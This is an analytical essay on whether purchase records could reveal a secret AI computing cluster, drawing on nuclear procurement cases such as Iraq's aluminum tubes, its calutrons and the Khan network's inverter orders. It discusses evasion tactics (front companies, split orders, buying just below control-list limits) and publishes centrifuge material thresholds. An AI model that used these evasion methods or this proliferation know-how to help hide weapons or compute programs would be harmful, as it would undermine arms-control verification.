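# Could purchases betray a secret AI cluster? A comparison with clandestine nuclear supply networks

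## What purchase records can show about a secret program

Procurement monitoring means watching what a state buys to learn what it is building. Intelligence agencies have long used it against covert nuclear programs, because even a secret program needs metals, machines and electronics, often from abroad. Buying them leaves orders, payments, shipping papers and supplier contacts, which together form the program's procurement footprint. In 2003, the seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya helped expose that country's secret uranium-enrichment program. A large cluster of artificial-intelligence (AI) chips also requires many purchases, and some governments may have reasons to hide such a cluster. Which purchases would reveal it?

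A purchase leaves an order with the seller, shipping papers with the carrier and the customs service, and a payment record with a bank. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data and financial intelligence among the methods that a government can use without the suspected state's consent. According to the paper, shell companies can disguise the payments, and a state that makes its own chips or settles for older ones may leave little trace in customs data.

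### What the two projects consume

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In a gas centrifuge plant, operators convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into thin cylinders, called rotors, that spin at very high speed in a vacuum. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, the gas near the axis becomes richer in uranium-235, and pipes carry that gas to the next machine. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant links thousands of them.

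A centrifuge plant needs strong, light material for its rotors, as well as bearings and magnets to hold them steady and electrical supplies to drive them. It also needs vacuum pumps, corrosion-resistant valves and piping, machine tools to shape the parts, and uranium. This equipment does not show what the plant is for. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that centrifuges that make reactor fuel can make weapon material once the operators rearrange them.

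An AI cluster is a large set of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100, that work together on one calculation. Its most demanding job is training, in which the chips run vast amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjust its numerical settings until its outputs improve. The chips constantly exchange results during training, so the cluster needs a fast internal network. It also needs cooling, because 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and nearly all of that becomes heat. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, lists what an inventory of an AI data center would have to record: accelerators, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, network hardware and cooling systems. The list should also include the transformers and switchgear that bring in the power.

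Purchases matter more as evidence of a secret AI cluster than of a secret nuclear program, because a cluster leaves no residue comparable to uranium particles. Uranium is fairly rare and emits radiation, which, as Baker observes, makes it unusually easy to track. An inspector can find particles of it by wiping a cloth across a surface. A data center takes in electricity and data and gives out heat and files, so anyone looking for a hidden one has to look for the hardware, the building, the power supply or the people.

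### From a purchase to a suspicion

Much of what either project needs is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian uses and uses in a weapons program or another controlled program. Barite, a dense mineral, can shield a hospital's radiotherapy room or a reactor. Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of it between 2002 and 2006. Syria later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, that the barite was for hospitals. But the shipping papers gave the use as acid filtration, and the Syrian agency had stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building at Dair Alzour that the IAEA judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. Baker cites the episode to show how a deceptive state can contradict itself. The purchase alone was weak evidence, because many lawful customers buy barite. It became suspicious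 because the two stated uses didn't match and because of when the deliveries stopped. The IAEA reached its judgment after the building had been destroyed, so the barite only supported an existing suspicion.

The end user is whoever finally operates the goods. If a trading company orders servers on behalf of a university, the university is the end user. A front company buys in its own name to hide the real buyer. For example, a small "cloud provider" in one country might order servers and forward them to a military laboratory in another. Exporting governments respond with end-use checks, which are visits or document reviews to confirm that the declared buyer has the goods. Wasil and colleagues cite the US State Department's Blue Lantern program for arms exports, in which officials check some buyers before granting a license, some before shipment and some after delivery.

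The base rate is the share of similar-looking buyers in the records who are acting for a secret program. If 1,000 firms order large transformers in a year and one is acting for a hidden cluster, the base rate is one in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a clue is if a secret program exists than if it does not. If 60 per cent of covert buyers would pay through a newly formed trading firm, and 3 per cent of lawful buyers do so, paying that way has a likelihood ratio of 20.

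These invented figures show why an analyst needs both. The odds before the clue are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 20 raises them to 20 to 999, which still leaves about fifty innocent buyers for every guilty one. An analyst hopes to find a distinctive purchase, one that a secret program makes far more often than lawful buyers do.

### Three tests of a purchase

A purchase reveals little when many lawful buyers want the same item, as they do with equipment for a 10-megawatt site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce limits on AI hardware, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide and notes that it is probably too low. (Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a single figure from the same research, about 500.) Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants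 also need such equipment for their heavy, steady loads, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in the United States alone. At a hundredth of that size, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts and millions of ordinary commercial customers with similar loads. A transformer order is therefore much harder to single out than an order for finished centrifuge rotors, which have very few lawful buyers.

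Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor inside an accelerator. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. With so few makers, their sales records cover nearly every first sale, and an investigator tracing memory needs the help of only three firms. The records are less useful after that sale, because knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it runs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would do better.

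A surge in chip imports can be a sign of a secret cluster, but it can also come from a reseller, from stockpiling ahead of new trade rules, or from a lawful company that is growing quickly. Wasil and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that a sudden surge in imports of high-end chips, far beyond what a region's declared facilities need, would indicate a violation. The test also depends on how well the analyst knows lawful demand. Buyers can also split a large order into small ones. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) addresses this problem for uranium by having states report exports of more than ten metric tons for non-nuclear uses, as well as smaller shipments to the same state if they total more than ten tons in a year. Adding up shipments works there because the reports go to one office and name the receiving state. A buyer who spreads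 orders over front companies in several countries can defeat this method.

Accelerators have few makers, which makes purchases easier to track, but many lawful buyers, which makes a secret program harder to spot. The number of lawful buyers is the main difference from centrifuge rotors. An order for rotors is suspicious in itself, while an order for accelerators is suspicious only because of its quantity or end user.

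### Who is hiding what, and from whom

A state may be evading another country's export controls. The United States, for example, restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). In such cases the acquisition itself is the violation, even if the cluster is not hidden. An analyst has to show that controlled goods reached a prohibited end user, and one well-documented shipment can be enough.

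A state may also be hiding computing capacity from its partners in an agreement that limits AI. It may have bought every chip lawfully and broken the agreement only by leaving some of them out of its declaration. A single traced shipment proves little in that case, because the chips in it might be among those the state declared. The analyst has to start with everything the state acquired, then subtract what it declared and what has broken or left the country. Baker and colleagues separate checking the declared uses of large-scale computing from confirming that there are no undeclared ones. They divide undeclared uses into unreported work in known data centers and work in data centers that nobody has reported. Purchase records help mainly with unreported data centers, because they can show that chips are missing from the count but not what a known cluster is computing.

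No agreement of this kind was in force in early October 2026. The literature still discusses proposals, as does *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a September paper on one hypothetical hiding place. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, which differ on how large a hidden cluster would have to be to matter. One would put any cluster above 16 H100s under monitoring, while another would ban only clusters above 10¹⁹ operations per second, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Researchers can study real cases of export control evasion, but they have to reason about evasion of an AI agreement by analogy, mostly from nuclear inspection, so their conclusions about it deserve less confidence.

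The evidence in purchase records also depends on whether the state imports its accelerators or makes them. An importer's purchases cross a border, so foreign sellers, carriers and customs officers hold part of the evidence in records the importer cannot destroy. A state with its own chip industry can move accelerators from factory to cluster without any foreign record of the sale. The evidence is then further up the supply chain, in purchases of manufacturing equipment, memory and materials.

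Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory could not produce frontier chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex to conceal. Their argument does not cover a known factory whose owners secretly divert part of the output, and they explicitly leave aside how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### What nuclear safeguards cover

The IAEA uses safeguards to check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample that material, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. This system suited declared sites but did poorly with secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb in the early 1990s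 by using undeclared facilities, and governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that widens what a state must report and where inspectors may go.

Under the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol, an exporting state must report its sales of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, giving the identity and quantity of the goods, the date, and the place where the buyer intends to use them. The importing state has to confirm the details only when the IAEA asks. The agency can therefore compare the seller's account of a sale with the buyer's. At some locations, inspectors may examine production and shipping records. They may also ask to take environmental samples at any location they specify, normally with 24 hours' notice. A state that cannot grant access only has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at nearby locations or by other means.

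Nuclear safeguards cover most states, but not equally. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, have only voluntary agreements, which cover civilian material and sites. According to the Arms Control Association, India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, have placed particular civil facilities under inspection. An AI agreement modeled on safeguards would have to bind the United States and China, which are among the states that nuclear safeguards restrict least.

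Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system, in which a state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. But he counted only a few known attempts at serious violations, and his count would not include a program that escaped notice altogether. He also found that the IAEA has no comprehensive process of its own for finding suspect sites. It learns of them mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which watch nuclear trade among other things.

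To work out what to look for, the IAEA and experts from member states have drawn up a model of an undeclared nuclear facility. It lists the industrial base, essential equipment and knowledge that a state would need to build and run one. The agency's analysts use the model to estimate how long each route to weapon material would take, and they look more closely at the shorter routes. AI has no inspectorate to draw up such a model or demand the records that would go with it. Krawec rates mandatory hardware inventories for AI data centers as having low feasibility because someone would first have to create a body with the power to require them.

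## How to tell a centrifuge purchase from an ordinary one

Exporting governments keep common lists of nuclear-related materials and equipment that need an export license, with numerical limits that separate rotor-grade steel from most other steel. An analyst can check the goods on an invoice against those limits, but this check can raise false alarms and miss real programs. In 2001 and 2002, most American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq wanted listed aluminum tubes for centrifuges, but the tubes were for rockets. In the 1980s, Iraq had equipped a different kind of enrichment plant, largely with unlisted goods.

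### The two control lists

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members to insist on safeguards when they supply non-nuclear-weapon states with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissionable material. Exporters had to agree on what that phrase covered, and their first common body, the Zangger Committee, grew out of this clause, according to the history reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 1975, after India tested a nuclear explosive. In a presentation to treaty members, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) counts 48 participating governments, compared with 39 in the Zangger Committee.

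The group maintains two lists, which the IAEA publishes as Parts 1 and 2 of INFCIRC/254. Part 1 is the "trigger list" of goods made for nuclear use, so called because exporting them triggers safeguards. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023), a state that lacks both nuclear weapons and comprehensive safeguards should receive such goods only in exceptional cases, when an existing facility needs them to operate safely. Part 2 covers dual-use goods. It was added in a 1992–1993 revision and lists about 65 items, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification.

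A centrifuge builder needs goods from both lists. A finished rotor is on the trigger list, but the metal it is made from is on the dual-use list because other industries also buy it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) call for exporting governments to obtain a statement of where and how the buyer will use dual-use goods. Governments should also consider whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer, which it would not if a hospital ordered rotor-grade steel.

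The dual-use limits below come from the July 2023 text. The IAEA published newer editions of both parts on 21 April 2026, which include the changes agreed from 2023 to 2025. The only 2025 change listed in the group's presentation concerns turboexpanders, machines used in making heavy water. The 2026 edition may also contain changes from 2024, so it is the one to check in a borderline case.

### Rotor materials and the machines that shape them

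When a thin-walled tube spins, the stress in its wall equals the density of the material multiplied by the square of the wall's speed. The tube bursts when this stress exceeds the material's strength, so the bursting speed is the square root of the ratio of strength to density. A material that is both strong and light therefore allows a faster rotor. The list states strength in megapascals (MPa), a measure of force per unit of area. Putting each of its limits into this formula gives the corresponding bursting speed for a rotor.

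| Material | Strength limit on the dual-use list | Approximate density | Bursting speed at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum alloy | 460 MPa | 2.8 g/cm³ | about 405 m/s |
| Titanium alloy | 900 MPa | 4.5 g/cm³ | about 450 m/s |
| Maraging steel | 1,950 MPa | 8.1 g/cm³ | about 490 m/s |
| Carbon fiber | 235,000 m (strength per unit of weight) | included in the limit | about 1,500 m/s for bare fiber |

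Real machines run below these speeds to leave a margin. A carbon-fiber tube also falls well short of the figure for bare fiber, because the resin that binds it adds weight and carries little of the load. According to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Pakistan's first production centrifuge, the P1, had an aluminum rotor, and its second, the P2, had a stronger maraging steel rotor that spun faster and let each machine enrich more uranium.

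The list covers high-strength aluminum alloys, those that can reach 460 MPa, in tubes or solid cylinders more than 75 millimeters across. Makers of aircraft, hydraulic cylinders and rockets also buy such alloys. The diameter limit excludes most bicycle frames and ski poles, some of which use equally strong metal, but it can't distinguish a tube for a centrifuge rotor from one of the same width for a rocket.

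**Maraging steel** is a nickel-rich steel that gains its strength from several hours at moderate heat. Centrifuge builders use it for rotor tubes, end caps and bellows, the flexible joints that connect the sections of a long rotor. Other customers use it for rocket-motor cases, aircraft landing gear and die-casting molds. Of the common commercial grades, grade 250 usually stays below the limit of 1,950 MPa, while grades 300 and 350 exceed it. Pieces that measure 75 millimeters or less in every direction are exempt.

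**Carbon fiber** makes the lightest and fastest rotors, but it also goes into aircraft, wind turbine blades, gas cylinders and sports equipment. The list covers fiber that exceeds a limit on either strength or stiffness, each divided by the fiber's weight per unit volume. The limits are 235,000 meters for strength and 12.7 million meters for stiffness. The stiffness limit is easy to exceed, since T300, a standard grade that the Japanese company Toray has sold for decades, reaches about 13.3 million meters based on its published stiffness and density. An order for listed carbon fiber is therefore weak evidence of a centrifuge program. An order for listed carbon-fiber tubes is stronger evidence, because the list covers only finished tubes with an inside diameter of 75 to 650 millimeters and walls no thicker than 12 millimeters.

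Flow-forming machines press rollers against a short, thick metal cylinder as it turns on a mandrel, a solid core that sets the inside diameter. This produces a longer tube with a thinner wall and no seam that could split at high speed. Makers of car wheels, gas cylinders and missile casings use the same process. The list covers machines that have three or more rollers and can be fitted with computer control, which includes many ordinary industrial models. It also covers mandrels for forming rotors with an inside diameter of 75 to 650 millimeters.

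The same range of diameters, which reflects the sizes of practical rotors, applies to tooling for bellows and to machines that wind fiber into tubes. The parts of one centrifuge have to fit together, so a program's orders for tubes, mandrels, end caps and bellows should have matching diameters even if different front companies place them. Two orders that match to the millimeter are better evidence than two large, unrelated orders.

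### Magnets, drives and vacuum equipment

**Ring magnets** hold the top of the rotor upright without touching it, which avoids friction. Electric motors, loudspeakers and electricity meters also contain them. The dual-use list has no entry for ring magnets. The trigger list covers magnetic bearings designed for centrifuges, and describes a ring whose outer diameter is at most 1.6 times its inner diameter. The ring's magnetic axis must normally lie within 0.1 millimeters of its geometric center. Strength alone would be a poor test, because the magnets in ordinary headphones far exceed the trigger list's figure of 80 kilojoules per cubic meter.

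Price is also a poor guide. In the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold Pakistan's enrichment laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets for roughly $70,000. An analyst who sorted transactions by value would have missed this sale, one of the most revealing nuclear purchases of the decade.

**Frequency changers** convert mains electricity into the high-frequency current that drives the centrifuge motor. A rotor 100 millimeters wide with a wall speed of 350 meters per second turns about 1,100 times a second, and a simple motor needs current of the same frequency. Mains current alternates at 50 or 60 hertz (cycles per second), and aircraft systems commonly use 400. The list covers units that operate at 600 hertz or more, supply at least 40 volt-amperes in more than one phase, and hold their frequency to better than 0.2 per cent. Makers of high-speed grinders, machine-tool spindles and some vacuum pumps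 need comparable drives.

The operating frequency of motor drives can be strong evidence of a centrifuge plant. In 2010, researchers at the security company Symantec found that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, interfered only with drives from two manufacturers running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. That range helped them conclude that the target was probably an enrichment plant.

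**Vacuum pumps** remove the air around the rotor, which would otherwise slow and heat it. The main pump entry on the dual-use list covers pumps with an inlet at least 380 millimeters wide and a pumping speed of at least 15 cubic meters a second. Pumps of that size suit large chambers, such as those for coating window glass or testing satellites, but a centrifuge plant can use smaller pumps. A separate entry covers scroll pumps, which trap gas between two spiral vanes, if they move at least 50 cubic meters an hour and have a bellows to keep the gas away from lubricants and outside air. This entry applies only if every surface that touches the gas is made of a listed material, such as nickel, aluminum or stainless steel.

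**Valves** control the uranium hexafluoride as it moves between machines. The gas attacks many metals and reacts with moist air, so the valves need tight seals and resistant linings. The list covers bellows-sealed valves at least 5 millimeters wide that are made of or lined with aluminum, nickel or an alloy with more than 60 per cent nickel. Chip factories and fluorine plants also handle corrosive gases and order similar valves.

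The trade in such equipment was large enough to hide purchases for several programs at once. Albright and Hinderstein write that, before reforms in the early 1990s, the German vacuum company Leybold Heraeus and its sister firms were major suppliers to secret weapons programs in Iraq, Iran, South Africa and Pakistan.

### Why the lists describe specifications

Export control lists define goods by technical limits because a list of brand names would be out of date as soon as a manufacturer renamed a product. Companies sell frequency changers under names such as variable speed drives, test equipment, generators and AC power supplies, and the same entry applies to all of them if the output qualifies. The limits also exclude most ordinary trade. A government could not license every sale of steel, but it can license the small share strong enough for a rotor.

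The list's wording blocks several easy ways to avoid its limits. It covers metal that heat treatment could bring to the strength limit, so a buyer can't avoid the controls by importing it soft and hardening it later. It also covers second-hand goods. A frequency changer inside a larger machine can fall under the list if it would meet the limits once removed. Some drives could exceed 600 hertz if their software allowed it, so the list also covers the programs and encryption keys that unlock the extra performance.

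Specification limits are public, so a buyer can order material just below them and accept a slightly worse machine. Checking a purchase against the limits also requires information that trade records often lack. For example, the international customs code for aluminum-alloy tubes does not include their strength, so an analyst with only customs data cannot tell whether a shipment crossed the limit. The order or the manufacturer's test certificate is far more useful.

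The group asks governments to require a license for unlisted goods too, if the buyer may intend them for a nuclear explosive program. This "catch-all" rule depends on someone already suspecting the buyer, and the group encourages members to tell one another when they refuse a sale under it. According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), the group's technical experts also discuss dropping controls on items that have become too widely available to control. All participating governments must agree before the list changes.

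Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement set stricter rules. Baker describes a monitored procurement channel that required Iran to notify the UN Security Council of a wide range of nuclear-related imports and obtain approval. Buying these goods outside the channel was a violation, whatever they were for. Iraq had no such channel for its aluminum tubes, and American agencies spent almost two years arguing about their purpose.

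### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In early 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6 aluminum alloy, each 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. The alloy typically has a strength of about 570 MPa, so the tubes exceeded both limits on the dual-use list, and UN restrictions barred Iraq from importing them. Intelligence services had a shipment stopped in Jordan that summer.

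Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuge rotors. They pointed to the strength of the alloy, the fine tolerances in the order, the price, and Iraq's use of middlemen. They also argued that the tubes' dimensions matched a centrifuge that the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe had built in the 1950s and described in public reports.

The government's centrifuge specialists, who work at the Energy Department, disagreed from the start. Zippe's rotor was roughly as wide as Iraq's tubes but only about a third as long, and its walls were thinner, at about 1 millimeter. Thicker walls make a rotor heavier, which strains the bearings and takes more power. They don't let it spin faster, because the extra metal adds as much load as strength. The tubes were also about half as wide as the centrifuge that Iraq had tested successfully before the 1991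 war, so using them would have meant going back to a less productive design. In May 2001, the department reported that Iraq had previously bought similar tubes to make rockets, which better explained the purchase.

Iraq had been producing an 81-millimeter artillery rocket, modeled on an Italian one, since the 1980s. IAEA inspectors had examined the rocket's tubes at an Iraqi factory in 1996. They were 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. The tubes in the order had the same dimensions and were made of the same alloy.

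The agencies disagreed in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, their joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. The CIA and most others judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and cited the tubes as a main reason, along with attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the program but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both of the majority's claims. It accepted the Energy Department's technical judgment and considered artillery rockets the most likely use. It also noted that Iraq was seeking a very large number of tubes and had done unusually little to hide the effort.

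The secrecy that the CIA did see was weak evidence, because Iraq was under an arms embargo and had to use middlemen for rocket parts as well as centrifuge parts. The tolerances were stronger evidence, because they seemed too fine for a cheap rocket. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on such weapons, advised that the tubes were very unlikely to be rocket casings. But an American rocket then in service used the same alloy with similar tolerances.

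IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. They interviewed engineers and collected design papers, purchase records and minutes of meetings, which showed how Iraqi committees had gradually tightened the rocket's specifications. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything other than rockets, and that Iraq was unlikely to have managed the considerable redesign needed to turn them into centrifuges. The inspectors also checked the magnets that Iraq had declared and found none that would work directly in a centrifuge bearing. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators then searched the country and found no revived enrichment program.

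The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that the information available before the war indicated the tubes were for rockets. It found that the CIA was wrong to say the tubes matched Zippe's centrifuge, and that the intelligence did not support the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. A presidential commission led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman reached a similar conclusion in its *Report to the President* (2005). The commission blamed poor analysis, especially the failure to examine the tubes with a proper knowledge of the weapons involved, and criticized the Army center for not knowing the rockets that were supposed to be its specialty.

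Most of the agencies estimated only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. They found that a centrifuge program could use such tubes with enough machining, but gave too little attention to how likely the same order was if no such program existed. The order was very likely for a country that already made a rocket with identical tubes. The tubes fitted the rocket without alteration and the centrifuge only after a redesign, so judged on the tubes' dimensions alone, the order should have lowered the estimated chance of a centrifuge program.

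The control list had worked as intended, since it covered strong tubes about as wide as a centrifuge rotor and these tubes met that description, but it couldn't be used to determine what they were for. The Energy Department was better able to judge their purpose because it compared their wall thickness with that of a particular centrifuge and a particular rocket, and because it checked what Iraq had bought before.

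### Iraq's electromagnetic separators

The opposite error had occurred a decade earlier. During the 1980s Iraq put much of its enrichment effort into electromagnetic separation. An electromagnetic separator turns a uranium compound into charged particles, accelerates them with a high voltage and sends them through a magnetic field inside a vacuum chamber. The field bends the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than the uranium-238, so the two land in separate collectors. Their paths differ in radius by about 0.6 per cent. In Iraq's larger machines, where the beam followed a half-circle 1.2 meters in radius, the two isotopes would have landed about 15 millimeters apart.

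The United States used such machines, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It stopped using them for large-scale enrichment soon after the war because they needed enormous amounts of electricity and labor. It later declassified much of the design, and Iraqi scientists worked from this open literature. They planned 90 separators at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and had eight running when the bombing began in January 1991.

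Western governments watched Iraq's nuclear purchases in those years, but they recognized only the ones for centrifuges and bomb components. German firms sold Iraq flow-forming machines, ostensibly for rockets, and German specialists supplied centrifuge designs. In March 1990, British customs officers at Heathrow seized electrical capacitors bound for Baghdad that could set off a nuclear weapon. These discoveries showed that Iraq wanted a bomb, and they drew attention to centrifuges, where Iraq was less advanced.

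The separators required iron for the magnets, copper for their windings, large power supplies and vacuum pumps. Foreign companies sold Iraq some of these goods, so at least the sellers and customs officers could see the purchases. No published account shows that a government linked them to enrichment before the 1991 Gulf War. Steelworks, power stations and chemical plants all buy such goods, and Iraq was rebuilding its industry after eight years of war with Iran. Iraq also built the separators itself, so it placed no order for a complete machine that might have revealed the project.

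Iraq left at least one clue about the design. André Gsponer, a physicist who had worked at the European laboratory CERN, later recounted that an Iraqi engineer had asked there in 1979 for construction details of a large research magnet. Such a magnet had many scientific uses. Only someone who thought a state might revive calutrons, which use large magnets to enrich uranium, would have connected the request to enrichment. Hardly anyone thought so, because cheaper methods had replaced calutrons decades before. Iraq cared less about the cost than about being able to build most of the equipment without help. An analyst could make the same mistake about AI by watching only for the newest accelerators while a state assembles a less efficient cluster from older ones.

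The suppliers had no common dual-use list until 1992, so no list would have helped. The present one covers separators whose ion sources can supply a total beam of at least 50 milliamperes. The group estimates that a single source of that size could produce at most 3 grams of highly enriched uranium a year from natural uranium. At that rate, it would need more than 8,000 years to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount from which the IAEA considers that a state could make a bomb. The limit is so low that the entry covers laboratory machines as well as production plants, including machines that separate other elements.

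The list also covers power supplies steady enough for electromagnetic separation. One entry is for units that deliver at least 20,000 volts and 1 ampere for eight hours while varying by less than 0.1 per cent, and another is for high-current units that are equally steady. Small changes in voltage or magnet current shift the beams and mix the two isotopes.

The coalition's target list shows how little the purchases had revealed. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), planners had two nuclear targets when the war began, and inspectors later identified more than 20 sites. After the war, an Iraqi defector described the electromagnetic program. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks rushing large disc-shaped objects away from a military site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Manhattan Project veterans recognized the objects as calutron parts.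 Iraq admitted to the program the following month.

### How inspectors learned of undeclared sites

Baker's finding that the IAEA depends on intelligence tips rests partly on the four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. The agency learned of the sites in the first three mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was acting under exceptional powers that the Security Council had granted after the war, rather than working mainly from its routine safeguards.

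Some details of this record are uncertain. An Iranian opposition group is usually credited with revealing Iran's first two secret sites in 2002, but Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already told the IAEA. Iran itself declared its later enrichment plant at Fordow, reportedly after discovering that Western agencies already knew about it. Nearly all the cases come from states without an Additional Protocol in force, so they are a poor guide to how well the IAEA would do with the wider powers the protocol gives it.

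Without that protocol, the agency has difficulty pursuing a suspicious purchase. It can ask the state to explain, and contradictory answers have sometimes helped, as they did with Syria's barite. It would need a special inspection to visit an undeclared site. In practice, governments expect such inspections only when there is already credible evidence of a violation, and an unexplained order for valves would fall far short of that. The IAEA held no special inspection in Syria even after Israel had bombed the suspected reactor.

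Baker doesn't say how many of the intelligence tips began with a purchase, and agencies seldom reveal what first caught their attention. Agencies do watch nuclear trade, so purchases may have contributed to some tips, but that isn't enough to count the three states as successes for procurement monitoring.

In April 2008, American intelligence officials told reporters that years earlier they had seen signs of North Korean purchases for an undisclosed site in Syria. The purchases did not lead them to the site, which they identified later from satellite images. They became confident that the building there was a reactor only in 2007, when they obtained photographs taken inside.

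## How the Khan network's centrifuge shipments were traced

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began buying centrifuge equipment for Pakistan's bomb program in the mid-1970s, and by the late 1980s he was also selling it to other states through a network of traders and workshops. The British government suspected the purpose of one early purchase almost at once but had no legal power to stop it. Western governments first seized a major shipment from the network in October 2003, by which time they had informants inside the network.

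### Pakistan's order for inverters

In May 1972 Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Two years later Urenco asked him to translate German centrifuge designs, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. By then a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium had approached a Dutch company for inverters, the frequency changers that drive centrifuge motors.

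In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters for an arms factory in Rawalpindi from the British branch of Emerson Electric, an American company. Officials had reason to suspect that the real destination was a centrifuge plant. They found no law that let them block the sale, so they allowed it.

Two years later Emerson received another enquiry from Pakistan, apparently in competition with an American and a West German firm. The specification had changed slightly, and British technical experts became more confident that the equipment was for centrifuges. Britain described both orders in a note to Washington. On 28 March 1978, Locke forwarded the note to a senior colleague at the State Department and added that the United States had no information about any Pakistani work on centrifuges (Locke 1978, *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*). According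 to Laufer, Khan's laboratory enriched uranium for the first time a week later.

Frank Allaun, a Labour member of Parliament, raised the matter publicly that July. According to Hansard (1978), Parliament's official record, he first asked about inverters that the German company TEAM was buying for Pakistan. The minister replied that equipment designed for centrifuges had not been under export control at the time. Allaun then asked whether the government had approved Emerson's sale. The trade secretary said it had not, and that Emerson would have needed a license only if the goods had been on the control list.

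A shipment left Tilbury docks for Pakistan in August 1978. Officials described it as an ordinary industrial power supply, and the government told Allaun that it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. A year later, according to Hansard (1979), Allaun told the Commons that the shipment had proved relevant to nuclear weapons. The new minister replied that he could not account for a decision by the previous government. Allaun also claimed that a third of Emerson's order had reached Pakistan before the government stopped the rest. The minister did not dispute the figure and said that inverters with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz had needed a license since 9 November 1978.

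Part of Emerson's Pakistani business came through Weargate, a company in Swansea. A minister told Parliament in June 1979 that Weargate did not manufacture anything, according to Hansard. It therefore had no evident use for industrial motor drives itself, and an order in its name did not identify the end user. British officials already knew of Weargate's role.

Emerson later volunteered information about a possible new order for Pakistan at a meeting with the Department of Energy, according to Nonpro Archive's summary of a 1980 file. The company had lost money on the Weargate contract and was willing to fill the new order, but it knew the sale would look bad if it became public.

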